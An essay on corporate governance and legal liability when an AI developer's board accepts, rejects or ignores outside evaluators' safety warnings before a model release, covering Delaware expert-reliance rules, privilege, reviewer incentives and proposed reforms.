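Imagine that outside evaluators test a model with a filter meant to block requests for help attacking computer systems, and find that a determined user can get past it about one time in twenty. They recommend a three-month delay to repair the filter and send their report to the board's safety committee, which can halt the release. If the developer releases the model on schedule, criminals will use it six weeks later to shut down a city's ambulance dispatch system, and two patients will die.

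| The committee's response | Shareholder's oversight claim | Attorney general | Jury in a negligence suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, and checks the repair | Almost hopeless | Little to object to | Evidence of care, but not a complete defence |
| Rejects with written reasons | Weak, unless the reasons reveal a forbidden motive or a breach of the law | Can check whether the directors believed their reasons | Proof that the company foresaw the danger; jurors judge the reasons |
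| Rejects in silence | Much stronger, but still needs proof of bad faith | Can question the directors under oath | Supports negligence, and perhaps punitive damages |

If the committee accepts the advice, it also has to make sure the company makes the repair. If the company waits three months and then releases the model with the same faulty filter, that might look worse than an honest refusal, because the minutes would prove that the directors themselves had thought the repair necessary.

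Suppose the committee rejects the advice and explains why. Its minutes record that the directors questioned the evaluators, heard from the head of security that competitors already sold similar models, and approved the release with closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. A shareholder would struggle to show bad faith, because the directors disagreed with the warning instead of ignoring it. An attorney general could check the explanation and, if the competitors' models were much weaker or the extra monitoring never began, ask whether the directors had believed what they wrote. At OpenAI, a reference to lost revenue would be especially damaging, because the company's charter forbids directors from considering investors' interests in safety decisions.

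The dead patients' families could use the same minutes against the company. The business judgment rule doesn't apply to their negligence suit, so jurors would decide for themselves whether the directors' reasons were good enough. The report would also help the families prove causation, because the attack happened within the three months the evaluators had asked for. If it had happened a year later, the families would have to show that the repair would have stopped it.

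Written reasons can even make jurors angrier. The economist W. Kip Viscusi asked nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service to judge carmakers that had decided against a safety improvement. They were no more lenient when the company had compared the improvement's cost with the lives it would save, and they tended to punish a company more if it had put a higher value on each life. The cases were hypothetical, and real jurors hear from both sides, but a company's lawyers would still hesitate to let directors write down such a comparison. However, Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability.

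If the committee doesn't respond, its minutes might record only that it received the report. In that case, no document would show that anyone considered the warning, which described almost exactly the harm that followed. Directors could still testify that they had discussed the report and disagreed with it, and poor record-keeping doesn't prove bad faith. A shareholder might not even get to see the report before she sues, because her inspection right covers material that directors received in connection with a board action, and this board took no action.

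An attorney general or an injured family could obtain the report, though the family would first have to file a suit that survives a motion to dismiss. In California, jurors may award punitive damages if they find clear and convincing evidence of despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in that conduct or approved it. If the board received a written warning and did not respond, that would be strong evidence on both points.

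An ordinary company's lawyers usually want directors to record their reasons, because directors can use those records to defeat oversight claims. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders to bring such claims, but victims can still use its records against it. Its lawyers therefore have less reason to encourage written explanations, unless they expect an attorney general to ask for them.

### When directors can rely on experts

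The law gives more protection to a board that follows advice. Suppose the evaluators had approved the model and turned out to be wrong. Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code (*§ 141. Board of directors*), directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the corporation's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. This protection also covers good-faith reliance on an outsider if the directors reasonably believe that the subject falls within that person's expertise and the outsider was selected with reasonable care "by or on behalf of the corporation".

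A plaintiff can overcome this protection in several ways. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) quotes six from the Delaware Supreme Court's judgment in *Brehm v. Eisner*. The plaintiff can show that the directors did not rely on the expert, did not rely in good faith, did not reasonably believe that the expert was competent on the subject, or were to blame for a careless choice of expert. She can also show that the board missed an issue so obvious that no advice could excuse the failure, or that its decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

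Directors who override their evaluators fail the first of these tests because they did not rely on the evaluators. They could say they relied on the head of security instead, since section 141(e) also covers reports from officers. But directors do not act in good faith if they accept only favourable advice and reject other opinions, according to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law*, a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the legal scholar Alexandros Rokas. The directors would therefore need to explain why they found the head of security more convincing. A good explanation would probably earn them the protection of the business judgment rule anyway, so section 141(e) would add little.

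The protection is also narrower than "fully protected" suggests. Uebler notes that the Court of Chancery applies it only to claims of carelessness. In one case, a director of ICN Pharmaceuticals had voted with his colleagues to award themselves bonuses. He argued that he had relied on pay consultants, but the court made him return his $3 million with interest. Uebler thinks the court misread the statute, which does not exclude directors with a personal interest. As long as the court's reading stands, section 141(e) does little to protect directors against an oversight claim, because such a claim alleges disloyalty. Most companies' charters already excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and Rokas accepts that the defence matters less often than one might imagine.

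Even when the defence succeeds, it only protects directors from damages, so a judge could still find that they breached their duty. After a 2014 Delaware ruling, the law firm Skadden (2014) argued that this gives conscientious directors too little protection, apparently because such a finding would hurt their reputations. Section 141(e) also covers only directors and members of board committees, so an officer who approves a release cannot use it, and neither can the company when a victim sues.

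Section 141(e) extends to charities. Under section 141(j), all of section 141 applies to a nonstock corporation unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, and the Delaware Code's *§ 114. Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) confirms this. But the OpenAI Foundation's directors get most of their information from people who work for OpenAI Group, a separate corporation. Those people are probably outsiders under section 141(e), so the directors would have to show that someone had selected them with reasonable care on the Foundation's behalf.

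Because of the selection requirement, section 141(e) might not protect directors who followed advice from evaluators appointed by an attorney general or a court rather than by the corporation. The business judgment rule should still protect those directors in most cases, but a cautious lawyer might prefer evaluators the company had chosen.

### How a board can avoid a damaging record

Directors who fear a critical report can choose reviewers who are unlikely to write one. Section 141(e) does little to discourage this, because it protects a board that relies on a lenient evaluator's approval unless a plaintiff can show that the directors chose the evaluator carelessly or in bad faith. A board that asks nobody for advice runs a greater risk, because a shareholder could claim that it had no system for learning about dangers. Directors can also avoid criticism more subtly by asking narrow questions.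 If they ask evaluators only whether a filter meets the company's own threshold, the evaluators may never say whether the threshold is sensible. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a similar habit in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The industry combined formal compliance with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

A board can also ask for oral findings, or have its lawyers commission the review. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential what clients and lawyers tell each other to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to an expert who helps the lawyer give that advice. A related rule protects documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

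Companies that suffer cyberattacks already work this way. Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, and the security firm CrowdStrike said outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about the effects. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company could read their conclusions, and preferred firms that did not know the client's systems well. Increasingly, they asked for no final report. One investigator recalled answering to a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and did not understand what was going on.

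When investigators do write a report, lawyers may still control its tone. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the researchers' finding that investigators are often told to avoid "gratuitous language" about best practices. The researchers' related paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), drew on 69 expert interviews, data on which firms worked together, and an online workshop that checked the findings. Interviews can't show how many later attacks these habits caused, but a company probably learns less from an attack when nobody writes a report on it.

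AI developers would find it harder to keep a routine safety review secret than an investigation after an accident. Courts increasingly ask whether a company would have prepared much the same report in the ordinary course of business, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, partly because the bank had already hired the firm for such work before the breach. A developer that evaluates every model before release would have trouble claiming that it commissioned one of those evaluations for its lawyers.

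Privilege has other limits. It covers communications but not the facts behind them, so a plaintiff could still ask an engineer how often the filter had failed. Directors who defend themselves by citing a report usually have to disclose it. Delaware also lets shareholders who show good cause see some privileged documents in suits against directors. A charity without members has nobody who could invoke that exception, unless a court extended it to an attorney general.

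### Why reviewers hold back

Reviewers have their own reasons to soften a report, and letting them report directly to the board may not help. In an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, those who reported high risks to the board's audit committee felt more personally threatened than those who reported them to management, and they lowered their assessments of fraud risk. The company was hypothetical, but the result suggests that a powerful audience can make reviewers more timid. Internal audit still seems useful, since Schuett cites studies that link it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But a board that wants candid reports may need to reassure its reviewers as well as give them direct access.

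Some reviewers also fear lawsuits. American hospitals have long dealt with this fear. Their committees of doctors examine colleagues' work and recommend sanctions, but the hospital's governing board usually makes the final decision. In the 1980s Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, sued doctors from a competing clinic who had tried to end his right to practise at the only hospital in town. A jury awarded him $650,000 under antitrust law, the judge tripled the award, and the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

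By then Congress had passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. It protects reviewers from most claims for damages if they made a reasonable effort to find the facts, gave the doctor a fair hearing and reasonably believed they were improving care. The act also requires hospitals to report serious sanctions to a national data bank. Most states have their own laws that keep review committees' records out of malpractice suits.

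Public Citizen, an advocacy group, found that by the end of 2007 almost half of American hospitals had never reported a sanction to the data bank. Some are small and may have had no dangerous doctors, but others probably avoided reporting, for instance by keeping suspensions below the 30 days at which reporting becomes mandatory. In 1999 the health lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared states and found no sign that stronger protection for reviewers led to more reported sanctions. Doctors may hold back mainly because they work with the people they judge, which immunity from lawsuits doesn't change. Evaluators who hope to examine a developer's next model are in a similar position.

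### Designs that would make avoidance harder

A developer could adopt most of the obvious remedies by contract. These remedies leave the final decision with the directors, so they avoid the legal problems of giving a panel a veto.

| Remedy | What a developer can arrange itself | What needs a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referral of major releases | A contract with evaluators, or a charter provision that is harder to repeal | A duty on every developer |
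| Written reasons for rejection | A contract or charter provision; at OpenAI, also an amendment to the California memorandum | A penalty for not answering |
| Copies to the attorney general | A contract that lets evaluators send them | A rule that sending a copy does not waive privilege |
| Delayed publication | A contract that fixes the date | A right to publish that the developer cannot bargain away |
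| Protection for reviewers and whistleblowers | A promise not to sue or retaliate, and to pay reviewers' legal costs | Immunity from other people's suits, and a right to sue over retaliation that no contract provides |

Mandatory referral is most useful when a board would otherwise not ask for a review. If every major release goes to evaluators, directors don't have to admit to a particular worry by requesting one. The developer would also find it harder to claim legal privilege over the reviews, because they are clearly routine. But it could still choose lenient evaluators or narrow their task, so the rule should specify what they must examine.

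A duty to give written reasons would prevent a board from rejecting advice silently. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. But federal law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation the NTSB sends him within 90 days and give detailed reasons for any refusal, and the replies are public. The NTSB has long reported that recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations. That doesn't prove the duty to reply works, because recipients also fear the next crash and many of them have no such duty. Coroners in England and Wales can require an organisation to answer a warning about future deaths within 56 days, but there is no penalty for failing to reply, and many organisations have replied late or never.

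Lawyers could easily turn an AI developer's reasons into boilerplate. Requiring directors to state what evidence would change their minds could prevent this. In the ambulance example, they might promise to withdraw the model if users got past the filter more than ten times in a week. An attorney general could later check whether that had happened and what the directors did.

Sending the evaluators' report to the attorney general would help most when the board stays silent, because somebody outside the company would know about the faulty filter before the attack. But in most American courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a government office loses the privilege against everyone else too, so developers would resist sending anything their lawyers had commissioned. The attorney general would also need staff who could recognise an alarming report among many reassuring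 ones.

Publishing a detailed account of a broken filter would help criminals exploit it. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but in the ambulance case the attack came after six weeks, so a warning after 90 days would be too late. It would be better to publish the evaluators' recommendation and the board's answer at once, and hold back only the technical details until the filter is fixed.

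A more radical option is to keep reviews out of damages suits. The National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident are inadmissible in such suits, though courts generally admit its investigators' factual findings. Schwarcz and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks. Companies would no longer need to involve lawyers to keep their response confidential, but they would have to disclose specific evidence about what went wrong. For AI, this would make boards more willing to ask for frank advice and reviewers more willing to give it. It would also make rejecting that advice less risky for directors, which seems unwise at a charity whose directors already have little to fear. If referral is mandatory, directors must ask for advice anyway, so much of the case for secrecy disappears.

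The law protects people who give warnings only in some cases. A 2016 federal law lets anyone, including a contractor, disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. It might not help an evaluator who reported a reckless but lawful release. Federal securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of those companies' contractors. It might cover an evaluator who revealed that a listed developer had misled investors about a safety test, but it probably wouldn't cover an evaluator at OpenAI, which isn't listed.

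California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report dangers and update them monthly on the company's response. The law also protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. An internal audit team, which Schuett suggests as a contact point for whistleblowers, could probably fill that last role. But the list does not include private evaluators, so an employee who took a warning to one might not be protected. Legislators could close this gap by adding evaluators to the list and protecting the evaluators themselves from retaliation.
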